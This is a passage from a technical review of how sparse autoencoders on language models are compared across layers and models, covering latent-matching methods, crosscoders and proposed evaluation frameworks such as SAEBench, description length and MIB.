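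## Comparing SAEs across layers and models

Most of the tests so far compare SAEs trained on the same activations, but auditors often need wider comparisons. An auditor with an SAE for each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers may want to know which to trust, which requires ranking SAEs trained on different activations. An auditor who has found a latent for deception may want to find it again at a later layer or in a newer model, which requires matching latents between two SAEs.

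### Why raw scores do not carry over

Loss recovered depends on how much zeroing the activation raises the loss, which differs between layers. In the earlier example, an SAE that raised the loss from 2.0 to 2.2 nats scored 0.98 because zeroing the activation raised the loss to 12. At a layer where zeroing raises the loss only to 4, an SAE that adds the same 0.2 nats scores 0.90, so its shortfall from a perfect score is five times as large.

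Explained variance has a similar problem, because in many transformers a few dimensions of the residual stream take far larger values than the rest. Suppose one layer's activations have a total variance of 1,000, and a single dimension accounts for 900 of it. An SAE that reproduces this dimension exactly and captures half of the remaining variance scores 0.95. At a layer without such a dimension, an SAE that captures half of the variance scores 0.50. The extreme values often occur mainly on the first token of a text, so leaving that token out helps. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* rescales every activation to length 1 before encoding it. This stops a few long activations from dominating the score, but one dimension can still dominate within each activation.

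Lim and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried to use one model to predict which latents are stable in another. One of their six statistics, the increase in squared error when a latent is set to zero, was spread 142 times as widely in GPT-2 small as in Pythia-70M. A classifier fitted on Pythia-70M therefore had an AUC of 0.414 on GPT-2, worse than guessing. After they rescaled each statistic by its mean and spread in GPT-2, the AUC rose to 0.772, not far below the 0.823 of a classifier fitted on GPT-2 itself.

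Matching L0 does not make two SAEs comparable either. An L0 of 64 is 1/8 of the 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M but 1/36 of the 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* notes that reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches the number of dimensions. It also found that, at a fixed L0, SAEs on larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error. An SAE on a large model can therefore look worse than an equally well-trained one on a small model.

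The right L0 may also change with depth. In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at a higher L0 in the second half of the model than in the first. L0 already varies across layers in public SAEs. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) lists the Gemma Scope SAEs that Neuronpedia describes for this model, with an L0 of 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, and mostly between 68 and 83 after that.

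Probing scores depend on what the layer encodes. If the model hasn't yet computed the topic of a text by layer 3, no SAE at layer 3 can have a good latent for it.

Comparisons between models add further complications:

- **Tokenisers.** Loss and L0 are averages per token, but models split text into tokens differently. An added loss of 0.2 nats per token is 0.05 nats per character if tokens average four characters, and 0.04 if they average five. Dividing by characters fixes the units for loss, and the same conversion works for L0.
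- **Widths.** A wider SAE has more latents to choose from for each token, so it can reach a low error more easily. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* calls comparisons of squared error across widths unfair for this reason.
- **Training data.** An SAE trained on web pages will probably do worse on conversations than one trained on conversations, so the choice of test text can decide the ranking.

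### Candidate common scales

**Added loss.** The simplest fix is to report the rise in loss itself, 0.2 nats in the example above, without comparing it to the loss from zeroed activations. This works reasonably well for two layers of one model, since both numbers are in the same units and start from the same unmodified loss. But SAEs with equal added loss may not be equally good, because later layers can partly make up for information lost at an earlier layer (researchers call this self-repair). An SAE at an early layer may therefore leave out more than its added loss suggests. Added loss also doesn't measure whether the latents are meaningful.

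The same increase in loss can represent very different drops in ability in different models, because lowering loss by 0.2 nats takes far more training for a strong model than for a weak one.

**Equivalent compute.** *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* proposes a scale that accounts for this. The researcher inserts the SAE, measures the model's loss, and estimates how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach that loss without an SAE. For an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, the estimate was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered.

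To see how the scale works, suppose that the loss of a family of models falls with compute $C$ as $L(C) = E + AC^{-\alpha}$, where $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The equivalent share of compute is then

$$\frac{C_{\text{equivalent}}}{C_{\text{original}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{original}} - E}{L_{\text{SAE}} - E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

In a hypothetical model family with $\alpha = 0.15$, if a weak model's loss is 1.0 above $E$, an SAE that adds 0.2 nats raises its loss to that of a model trained with about 30% of the compute. If a strong model's loss is 0.3 above $E$, the same 0.2-nat increase raises its loss to that of a model trained with about 3% of the compute.

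This makes the scale attractive for comparing models, but using it requires a reliable curve of loss against compute for each family. OpenAI had one for GPT-4, but an outsider would need a series of models trained in the same way, such as Pythia. The result is also sensitive to the estimate of $E$, especially for strong models. Within one model, the scale ranks layers exactly as added loss does, because lower added loss always means higher equivalent compute. The 10% figure comes from 64-token passages, which the paper acknowledges may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

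**Score relative to a supervised probe.** For concept detection, a researcher can train an ordinary probe on the same activations and report how much of its advantage over guessing the SAE keeps. The calculation is the same as for frozen controls, with the SAE in place of the control and the probe in place of the trained SAE. An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking:

| | Early layer | Late layer |
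|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a supervised probe | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy of the best latent | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Share of the probe's advantage kept | 90% | 67% |

The late layer has the better latent, but the early SAE captures a larger share of the information available at its layer. The late layer is the better choice for an auditor who wants a detector, while the share matters more for comparing training methods.

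The share becomes unreliable when the probe barely beats guessing. If the probe's accuracy is 0.52 and the latent's is 0.51, the share is 50%, but ordinary scoring noise of 0.009 in the latent's accuracy would move the share by 45 percentage points. Researchers would have to set a minimum probe accuracy and leave out layers that fall below it. A low share may also mean only that the probe combined many features. Like other probing scores, the share covers only labelled concepts and would not reveal a broken decoder.

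**Gain over a frozen control.** The last candidate is the SAE's score minus the score of a control SAE, which is trained on the same layer but has some parts frozen at random values. The subtraction removes the part of the score that comes from the layer's activations being easy to work with. In the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B, the trained JumpReLU SAEs scored 0.70 on single-latent probing at layer 12 and 0.81 at layer 19. Their gains over the best control were 0.01 and 0.07, or 5% and 23% of their advantage over guessing. The small gain at layer 12 suggests that the SAE there had learned almost nothing that the test could detect.

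A gain is meaningful only if the test works at that layer and the control has trained properly. Either condition can fail, since RAVEL did not work at layer 19 and one of the controls on Llama-3-8B did not train properly. Researchers also have to train new controls for every layer and model, so this scale takes the most work of the four for someone who has only downloaded the SAEs.

Each scale corrects for something different: the effect of zeroing, the strength of the language model, the information in the layer, or the contribution of random directions. The scales can rank the same SAEs differently, and little evidence yet shows which ranking best reflects how well the SAEs recovered the model's features.

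### Following a latent from layer to layer

Researchers can match latents between SAEs without determining which SAE is better. Matching is fairly easy between neighbouring layers, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream and leaves most of the existing content unchanged. A feature should therefore have much the same direction at layers 19 and 20.

Balagansky and colleagues use this in a method called SAE Match. It pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one, as in matching across seeds, but looks for the pairing with the smallest total squared distance between their weights. It needs no text, only the two SAEs. The distances also take account of the fact that activations grow longer in later layers. In a JumpReLU SAE, the latents' thresholds $\theta_i$ grow along with the activations. The method multiplies each decoder direction by its threshold before comparing, so the decoder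 part of the distance is

$$\lVert \theta_i d_i - \theta'_j d'_j \rVert^2$$

Suppose a latent has a threshold of 2 and the next layer has two candidate matches. The first has a cosine similarity of 0.90 and a threshold of 6, and the second has a similarity of 0.85 and a threshold of 2. The first is closer in direction alone. When thresholds are included, the squared distance is 18.4 for the first and 1.2 for the second, so the method selects the second, which has a similar scale to the original latent.

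To test the matches on Gemma-2-2B, the team had a language model compare the Neuronpedia descriptions of matched latents and label them as the same, possibly the same or different. Including the thresholds gave better matches. Similarity declined gradually from starting layers 10, 12 and 20 but remained substantial for about five layers. In the first ten layers, almost no matched latents had the same description.

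Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame the uneven L0 of the early SAEs. When they chose SAEs with more similar L0 values, matched latents from one layer reconstructed the next layer better. In a separate test on layers 20 and 21, reconstruction was best at an L0 of about 70. An apparent break between two layers may therefore come from the SAEs, even if the model's features continue unchanged.

However, reconstructing the next layer is a weak test of the matches. The team encoded the activation at one layer, moved each latent's value to its match in the next layer's SAE, and decoded with that SAE. In later layers, this worked about as well as using the starting layer's own reconstruction in place of the next layer's activation, and in early layers it worked worse. The good results in later layers may be mostly because the residual stream changes little between those layers.

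Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, drop the one-to-one rule. They take a latent at the end of a layer and find the most similar decoder direction in three other SAEs, which cover the residual stream before the layer, the output of the layer's attention heads, and the output of its feedforward block (MLP). The pattern of similarities suggests where the latent came from:

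| Similar to a latent in the earlier residual stream | Similar to a latent in the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Carried over from the previous layer |
| Yes | Yes | Carried over and processed |
| No | Yes | New at this layer |
| No | No | Unexplained by this method |

Linking these matches across successive layers gives a flow graph, which traces a latent back towards the start of the model. After layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, fewer latents seemed to originate in the MLP and more seemed to carry over from earlier layers.

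Laptev and colleagues also tested whether the matches are causal. At layers 6, 12 and 18, they removed a latent's apparent predecessor from the activation and checked whether the latent still fired. Removing the most similar predecessor switched the latent off much more often than removing one picked at random from the five most similar. This baseline is stricter than picking from all latents, because all five candidates resemble the latent. The result supports choosing the best match but doesn't show how often removing an unrelated latent would also switch the latent off.

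### Matching by context

Decoder directions become less useful over longer distances, because the model transforms its representations along the way. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, compare latents by the contexts in which they fire. For each latent they collect the tokens with its highest activations and give each token a weight proportional to the activation. They then look up the language model's activations on all these tokens at one shared layer. The distance between latents $i$ and $j$ is the least effort needed to turn one weighted collection into the other:

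$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi \ge 0}\sum_{p,q}\pi_{pq}\,c(z_p,z_q)$$

Here $z_p$ and $z_q$ are activations from the two collections, $c$ is the cost of moving between them, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved. The weights moved to or from each activation must add up to that activation's weight in its collection. Two latents can be close even if they share no tokens, as long as the model represents their tokens similarly.

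Cao and colleagues compared this method with decoder matching. For 100 latents in each setting, a language model described each latent and its match, and judged whether the two descriptions were similar. The table gives the share of pairs it judged similar. "Chained" means matching through every layer in between.

| Model and layers | Contexts | Decoder cosine | SAE Match | Chained decoder cosine |
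|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68% | 66% | 56% | – |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23% | 20% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | 59% | 20% | 17% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 25 | 34% | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 0 and 25 | 35% | 8% | 8% | 4% |

On GPT-2, the new method's lead is mostly too small to distinguish from sampling error. The paper's confidence intervals reflect only repeated judgments of the same 100 pairs, and a rate near two thirds measured on 100 pairs has a standard error of almost five percentage points. On Gemma-2-2B the lead is far larger, but the comparison puts decoder matching at a disadvantage, because the Gemma SAEs read the MLP outputs, which each layer computes anew, while the GPT-2 SAEs read the residual stream, where directions persist across layers.

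The judge's scores may also be biased towards the new method, since they rely on descriptions based on the tokens where latents fire, and the method matches latents by those same tokens. Cao and colleagues also replaced latents with their matches and measured the model's loss. This could have provided an independent check, but on Gemma-2-2B the losses for all methods at a given pair of layers differed by less than 0.001 nats, so the test barely distinguished them.

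A more independent test used latents that respond to sums such as "3+5=". The researchers recorded each latent's activation on all 100 sums of two single digits to show what it responds to, such as a first number of 5. Volunteers who didn't know which method had proposed which match ranked the context method well above the others. Because the test covered a single layer, it is evidence that the method picks up fine differences in meaning, but not that it is accurate between distant layers.

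Chaining probably did badly on GPT-2 because some matches change meaning at each step. If 66% keep their meaning each time, as between layers 5 and 6, about 8% keep it over six steps, which is also the table's figure for layers 5 and 11. Laptev and colleagues use chaining to trace how a latent's meaning changes, so a different meaning at the end isn't necessarily an error. But for finding the same feature at a distant layer, it is better to match the two layers directly.

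### Matching latents in different models

Researchers can compare latents from two models by running both models on the same text and looking for latents that fire on the same tokens. They can't compare the decoder directions directly. A direction in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries and one in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584, and even when two models have the same number of dimensions, there is no reason to expect those dimensions to correspond.

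Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in four steps:

1. Record the activations of every latent in both SAEs on the same tokens, and pair each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly.
2. Drop pairs that fire mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs with no word in common among their five strongest tokens.
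3. Drop pairs in which several latents chose the same partner.
4. Compare how the remaining latents are arranged in the two models, using their decoder directions.

The team used two measures for the last step. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds combinations of dimensions in the two models that vary together across the paired latents, and averages their correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every two latents within each model and checks whether the same pairs are near or far apart in both.

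Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with an average of 0.009 for random pairings of the latents. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with about 0.0004 for random pairings. Both scores are far above chance, but the low RSA score shows that the distances between latents in one model match those in the other only weakly. The SVCCA score can be high despite such differences because the method allows some directions to be stretched and others shrunk. Middle layers matched best, and the first layer of each model was not significantly similar to any layer of the other.

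The random baseline matters most for small groups of latents. Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents for single topics. In two Pythia models, 24 emotion latents scored 0.83, while random pairings within the group scored 0.15. In the first- and second-generation Gemma 2B models, 21 country latents scored 0.39 and random pairings scored 0.17, and the difference was not significant.

These results cover a minority of the latents, since the filters usually kept about 20% of pairs, and only 7% in a comparison of two Llama models. Lan and colleagues explain that many latents probably have no counterpart, and that forcing them into pairs would lower the score. That is reasonable, but a score of 0.70 then describes only the best-matched part of two dictionaries. Requiring a shared word may also raise the score, since two models could arrange latents for particular words similarly without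 sharing more abstract features. Comparing the score with random pairings of the same filtered latents can't rule this out.

Correlations are also less reliable for rare latents. The Gemma comparison used only 22,500 tokens, so a latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens would fire about twice. If two such latents each fire only once, and by chance on the same token, their correlation is perfect. Transferring a label for a rare behaviour from one model to another requires far more text, preferably text in which the behaviour occurs.

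The method also requires both models to use the same tokeniser, because it compares activations token by token. This excludes most comparisons between models from different developers. Averaging activations over words or sentences would avoid this problem, but it would blur latents that respond to parts of words.

### Training one dictionary for several models

Matching after training is unnecessary if the SAEs share their latents from the start. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, train a single set of latents for several models at once. Each model $i$ has its own encoder and its own decoder $D^{(i)}$, but latent 500 is supposed to mean the same thing in all of them. At every training step, the program picks one model at random, encodes its activations as $z^{(i)}$, and uses this one code to reconstruct the activations of every model on the same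 inputs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j}\left\lVert x^{(j)} - D^{(j)}z^{(i)}\right\rVert$$

It then updates the encoder and decoder of the chosen model. A latent lowers the error most if it stands for something that all the models represent.

The team trained such an SAE on DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard image classifier, and found shared latents for colours, shapes, parts and whole objects. Latents shared by more models tended to matter more. DINOv2 also had latents that the other two lacked. These results don't show whether the method would work as well on language models, where different tokenisers would make it harder to give every model the same inputs.

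Crosscoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, follow a similar idea. They can connect several layers of one model, or one model before and after fine-tuning. The second use is attractive for safety work because a latent that exists only in the fine-tuned model might show what fine-tuning added.

But the original sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. The penalty multiplies a latent's activation by the combined length of its decoder directions in the two models. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length $a$ to model A's activations and one of length $b$ to model B's. If the latent's contributions to the two reconstructions point the right way and have lengths $u$ and $v$, the loss is

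$$(a-u)^2 + (b-v)^2 + \lambda(u+v)$$

The loss is lowest when $u = a - \lambda/2$ and $v = b - \lambda/2$, with any negative value replaced by zero. With $\lambda = 1$, $a = 3$ and $b = 0.4$, this gives $u = 2.5$ and $v = 0$. The latent has no decoder direction in model B, so an auditor would conclude that only model A has the feature, although model B has a weaker version of it.

The same penalty also fails to discourage duplicates. The penalty is $\lambda(u+v)$ for one shared latent and $\lambda u + \lambda v$ for two separate latents, one for each model, and these are equal. Training can therefore split a shared feature into two latents that each look exclusive to one model. A TopK rule removes the penalty on length and also discourages splitting because two latents would use two of the $k$ available places.

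Universal SAEs use TopK, but their training objective can produce the opposite error. Suppose only model A has a feature for snow, only model B has one for skis, and the two usually appear in the same pictures. A single latent for both would help reconstruct both models' activations, and it would look like a universal concept even though neither model has the other's feature. Thasarathan and colleagues report that joint training found shared representations that separately trained SAEs had missed. Some of these may be real, but telling them apart from such coincidences would require pictures in which the concepts appear separately, such as snow without skis.

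### Checking the matches

The studies above use different baselines. Balagansky and colleagues compare their pairing with the original order of the latents, Laptev and colleagues pick from the five best candidates, and Lan and colleagues shuffle the pairs. Cao and colleagues include no random matches. The judge accepted only 4% of the pairs from their weakest method in one setting, which suggests that it rarely accepts unrelated descriptions, but they could easily have measured this directly.

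*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses a more informative control for SAEs on image models. It shuffles the matched pairs so that every latent gets another latent's partner. The shuffled pairs contain the same latents as the real ones, so a test that accepts both equally often can't be measuring whether paired latents correspond.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes another 2026 benchmark, which judges several matching methods by what happens when researchers remove a latent or substitute its match. Like the image study, the benchmark matches SAEs that differ only in their random seed. This is the easiest case because the activations are identical, and a method that succeeds there could still fail between distant layers or different models.

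A match rate between layers is hard to interpret without the match rate between SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds. In GPT-2 small, a typical latent recurred in about three quarters of the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues retrained on the same layer. If 60% of latents have a match at the next layer by the same test, the model's features may differ very little between the two layers, because even a perfect matching method would miss the latents that one of the SAEs happened not to learn.

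Gemma Scope's SAEs share their starting weights, but a baseline used by Balagansky and colleagues gives some evidence that this didn't largely determine their latents. If it had, latent 12 at one layer would usually resemble latent 12 at the next, but pairing latents by their original numbers gave poor matches.

### Which layers and models the open SAEs cover

SAEBench, the best-known comparison of SAE designs, covers few layers and models. Karvonen and colleagues trained their own SAEs for it on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, so conclusions about which architecture is best rest on two of the models' 38 layers. They also scored Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 to a million latents on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which extends the range of widths and adds a larger model, but only for JumpReLU SAEs.

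Other public collections cover more layers and models:

- **Gemma Scope** has SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 models, at several sparsity levels, for the residual stream, the attention heads and the MLP outputs. It is the main resource for comparing layers, as long as the user picks SAEs with similar L0 values. The attention SAEs read a vector with 2,048 entries instead of 2,304, so Laptev and colleagues had to train their own before they could compare directions.
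- **Gemma Scope 2** covers the whole Gemma 3 family. Because these models share a tokeniser, researchers could use it to study how scores and latents change over a hundredfold increase in size.
- **Llama Scope** covers Llama-3.1-8B. Its developers trained TopK SAEs and then converted them to JumpReLU.
- **EleutherAI's SAEs** for Pythia models have 32,768 latents. Lan and colleagues used them to compare Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M.
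- **OpenAI's SAEs** include a full set for GPT-2 small. For GPT-4, OpenAI released a viewer for the latents of its largest SAE.

Comparisons between these collections mix differences between models with differences between training recipes. When Lan and colleagues compared two Llama models, the library they used had only one SAE for Llama 3, at layer 25. It was a Gated SAE with 65,536 latents, while the SAE for Llama 3.1 was a JumpReLU SAE with 32,768. The low SVCCA score of 0.3 could come from differences between the models, the SAE architectures or the SAE widths, or from the late layer.

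Lim and colleagues avoided most of these differences by training their own SAEs on three Pythia models and GPT-2 small. They read the activations halfway through each model, gave every SAE 16 latents per dimension and a $k$ of 64, and used text from the same dataset. With this design, their classifier for stable latents carried over from Pythia-70M to Pythia-410M with almost no loss of accuracy. Because $k$ is fixed, the smaller models still have more active latents per dimension, and the halfway point may not be the same stage of processing in every model. But a difference between SAEs trained this way is much more likely to come from the models than a difference between two downloaded SAEs is.

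## What a general framework would have to measure

A general framework would let someone judge the quality of an SAE from any layer or model, including for uses nobody has tested yet. It would have to meet at least nine requirements, each of which follows from a fault in existing scores.

| Requirement | Best existing test | What the test leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the model's computation | Changing latents and checking the model's answers, as in RAVEL | Behaviour beyond a few attributes of cities and people |
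| Recovery of the model's features | MCC on synthetic data, and board positions in chess models | Features of a language model that nobody has listed |
| Explanations that hold in both directions | Autointerp together with sensitivity | Precision on ordinary text, where most latents rarely fire |
| Coverage of the whole dictionary | Autointerp on a random sample of latents | Rare latents, which most tests drop |
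| Separation of concepts | The absorption metric and RAVEL | Concepts other than first letters and a few attributes |
| Reproducibility | Matching dictionaries from different seeds | Whether the latents that recur are correct |
| Gain over random and supervised baselines | Frozen controls, supervised probes and supervised dictionaries | Searches for unknown concepts, where no supervised baseline exists |
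| A scale shared across layers and models | Equivalent compute, or the share of a probe's advantage that the SAE keeps | Whether either scale reflects how many features the SAE recovered |
| Enough precision to rank similar SAEs | Repeated training and scoring, with sae-probes as the main metric | Whether a steady score is also a correct one |

An explanation holds in both directions if the latent fires on the text its description covers and on no other text. The last three requirements apply to the scores more than to the SAE, since even an excellent SAE will look ordinary on a test that is too noisy or has no baseline.

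### SAEBench's design requirements

Karvonen and colleagues set five requirements for SAEBench: diversity, extensibility, speed, automation and reproducibility. Only diversity concerns what the suite measures, and the other four make it practical to run. They use "reproducibility" to mean that the same SAE always gets the same score, not that retraining finds the same latents. None of the five requires evidence that a metric tracks quality, so the suite could include SCR and TPP before anyone had checked them against known features.

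The suite's limit of one to two hours also rules out frozen controls and comparisons across seeds unless someone has already trained the extra SAEs, because training takes much longer than that.

### Description length as a single score

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes one score that could replace the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. It treats an SAE as a way to send activations. The sender transmits the decoder once, then a short code for each token, specifying which latents are active and how strongly. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the best is the one that needs the fewest bits in total.

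For an SAE with $D$ latents, the code for one token takes at most about

$$\text{DL} \approx L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, where $B$ is the number of bits for each activation strength and $\log_2 D$ is the number needed to identify the latent. With $B = 7$, the formula gives these results for GPT-2 small:

| Method | L0 | Entries in the dictionary | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public SAE on layer 8 | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
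| Sending the 768 activation values directly | – | – | 5,376 |
| A lookup table for every possible passage of 128 tokens | 1 | $50{,}257^{128}$ | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the lookup table, but that figure comes from multiplying the two terms that the formula adds. The SAE still has the shortest description. As Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison favors the SAE because it captures only 93% of the variance, while the other two methods are exact.

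A smaller lookup table shows why description length must also include the decoder. If the table has one entry for each of 500 million training tokens, its code takes only about 36 bits per token, far fewer than the SAE's. The paper leaves the decoder out of these estimates because its size is fixed and becomes negligible when spread over enough tokens. That is true of an SAE, but the lookup table needs a new 5,376-bit entry for every token, so its description is longer than the SAE's only if the decoder is included.

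Description length also penalises some unnecessary latents. Suppose two features each occur on 10% of tokens. An SAE can have one latent for each, or add a third for tokens that have both. The third latent always lowers L0, because one latent fires instead of two on those tokens. If the features are independent, recording which latents fire takes 0.938 bits per token with two latents and 0.954 with three, so description length is lower with two. But if the features occur together on 8% of tokens, three latents take only 0.685 bits, so description length is lower with the third latent even if the model has only the two features.

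Description length doesn't solve feature absorption either. In the earlier sample of 1,000 tokens, recording when the "starts with S" and "snake" latents fire takes 0.332 bits per token, compared with 0.310 if the "snake" latent has absorbed the other. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging latents in trees, so that the code includes an entry for "snake" only when "starts with S" is active. The correct dictionary then also takes 0.310 bits per token, so the two dictionaries tie.

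The paper's experiment used images of handwritten digits. At a fixed reconstruction error, the SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that many digits share. Wider, sparser SAEs learned something close to whole digits, and narrower, denser ones learned small fragments. The result is encouraging, but a language model has no equally obvious set of features to look for. Ayonrinde and colleagues also state that they do not guarantee that an SAE's features are the true ones. Description length is therefore a good candidate for judging SAEs as descriptions, but it does not test whether they recover the true features.

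### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares SAEs with other ways of finding what a model uses to do a task. Its four tasks are completing sentences with the right name, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. One of its two tracks tests methods for finding circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a task. The other, which includes SAEs, tests methods for finding causal variables.

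A causal variable is a quantity that a correct method for the task would have to track, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. To test whether some latents encode this variable, the evaluators run the model on two questions, one with the right answer at D and one with the right answer at B, and copy the latents' values from the second run into the first. If the latents encode the position, the model should answer B. The pairs of questions are the same for every method, and a private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the benchmark.

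SAE latents did no better than neurons, here meaning the individual entries of the activation vector. The best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples to learn which directions to swap. That training gives DAS an advantage on a known task, so the comparison with neurons counts more against SAEs, since neither neurons nor latents were trained on the task and SAEs are meant to provide better units than neurons. In SAEBench, latents easily beat single entries of the residual stream at detecting concepts, so their advantage seems to be in detection rather than control.

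Researchers later used the benchmark for a public competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear components substantially improved results on causal variables. If the model stores some variables nonlinearly, an SAE that adds up fixed directions may be unable to isolate them. But a flexible method might also produce the right answer without finding the variable that the model uses, so better scores alone don't show that the model stores variables nonlinearly.

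The benchmark measures how faithfully an SAE reflects the model's computation more directly than most of SAEBench does, but only on tasks the model can do. GPT-2 small completed 92% of the name sentences correctly but answered 3% of the science questions correctly. An SAE for GPT-2 can't be compared with one for Llama-3.1-8B on a task that GPT-2 fails.

### A broader proposal from 2026

Barez and colleagues propose a framework for all of mechanistic interpretability, with specific recommendations for SAEs. It has five dimensions:

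- **Attribution faithfulness** compares a latent's estimated importance with what happens when researchers change it.
- **Completeness** covers how much of the activations and the behaviour the latents account for.
- **Stability** covers changes of seed, settings and wording.
- **Causal validity** asks whether the latents are necessary, sufficient and specific to a behaviour.
- **Human interpretability** includes whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do.

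Necessity is the share of performance lost when researchers replace the latents' values with reference values. Sufficiency is the share that remains when they replace everything else. The proposed protocol also requires researchers to include baselines, such as random directions and supervised probes, and to report results on all five dimensions, including failures.

Some of the formulas would need more work before anyone could use them to compare SAEs. Specificity, for example, is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. If changing a latent has an effect of 0.50 on the target and 0.05 on each of five controls, its specificity is 0.67. With 20 such controls, the same latent has a specificity of 0.33. Two teams would therefore have to use the same controls to compare their results.

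Barez and colleagues call the framework a starting point. They acknowledge that its thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, its human studies are expensive, and its results will depend on the task. They describe two other recent proposals, a shared platform for auditing claims and a set of criteria from the philosophy of science, as largely conceptual.

The four frameworks cover different parts of the list:

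| Requirement | SAEBench | Description length | MIB | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to computation | Partly | No | On four tasks | Yes |
| Recovery of features | No | No | A few known variables | No |
| Explanations in both directions | Mostly one | No | No | Partly, through user studies |
| Coverage of the dictionary | A sample | Yes | No | No |
| Separation of concepts | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
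| Reproducibility on retraining | No | No | No | Yes |
| Random and supervised baselines | Partly | No | Supervised methods and neurons | Yes |
| Shared scale | No | Partly, in bits | Partly, through shared tasks | No |
| Precision for similar SAEs | No | Untested | Untested | Uncertainty estimates only |

Combining all four would still leave recovery almost untested, and nobody has shown that the combination could rank similar SAEs.

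### Why no complete framework exists

The basic obstacle is that real models have no answer key. In their circuit track, Mueller and colleagues wanted to measure what share of the true circuit each method found. They couldn't calculate this for an ordinary language model, or even say what the best and worst possible scores would be, so they trained a model to do the name task through a circuit they had chosen. This provides an answer key for that model, but not for Gemma or Llama.

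Researchers also disagree about what a good SAE is. Korznikov and colleagues discuss the objection that a concept may match several latents together but no single latent. They reply that people label individual latents and steer with them, so an SAE of this kind would fail at its main uses. They also probed with groups of five latents, and the best frozen control came within 3% to 8% of the trained SAE. Five latents are few for testing whether latents are meaningful as a group, and a larger test would not settle whether such an SAE deserves a high score.

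Even people who agreed on the requirements would have to trade them off against each other. In GPT-2 small, for example, raising $k$ in TopK SAEs improved reconstruction but made the latents less stable. No measurement can determine how much stability a given improvement in reconstruction is worth.

Checks of the metrics against known features have relied mainly on synthetic data, so *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* could not include RAVEL in them. Synthetic checks can also be misleading. With 100 latents ablated, TPP's correlation with MCC was 0.46 on features the SAEs had room to learn, but 0.75 on features that were probably too rare for them to learn. The second correlation should have been near zero, so TPP scores depended on something other than whether the SAEs had found the tested features.

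Finally, a full evaluation would take a lot of computing time. Training one SAE and its frozen controls with three seeds takes about 144 hours on one graphics processor. Doing this for all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B would take about 3,700 hours, or five months. Using five L0 values would raise that to over two years, for a single width and architecture on a small model.

### One general score or a test for each use

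People who design SAEs have the strongest case for a general score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* argues that progress on architectures requires "stacking small improvements" that current benchmarks can't reliably detect. If every team picks its own tests, nobody can tell which changes to keep. The paper calls for benchmarks that rank SAEs by overall quality, though not necessarily with a single number, and describes the problem as solvable. It recommends more varied datasets, more reliable probes, and a way of choosing latents that carries over from one training run to the next.

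People who publish SAEs have a similar need, since they can't know how others will use them. An auditor who is looking for unknown concepts also has this need, because they have no task on which to test the SAE.

Karvonen and colleagues instead prefer a range of scores. An average would hide the fact that Matryoshka SAEs do well on concept tests but less well on reconstruction, and the SAE with the best average would depend on how the scores were weighted. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found meaningful features in models trained on artificial grammars, but changing those features did not have the intended effects. After proposing a new way to train SAEs, the paper suggests that a single protocol for all tasks and types of data may be hard to design. The same difficulty would affect evaluation.

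Researchers currently rely mostly on separate tests. In October 2026, Vafaii and colleagues judged their new method by reconstruction, sparse probing and RAVEL, and did not combine the scores. They used three training runs for their method and five for the baselines.

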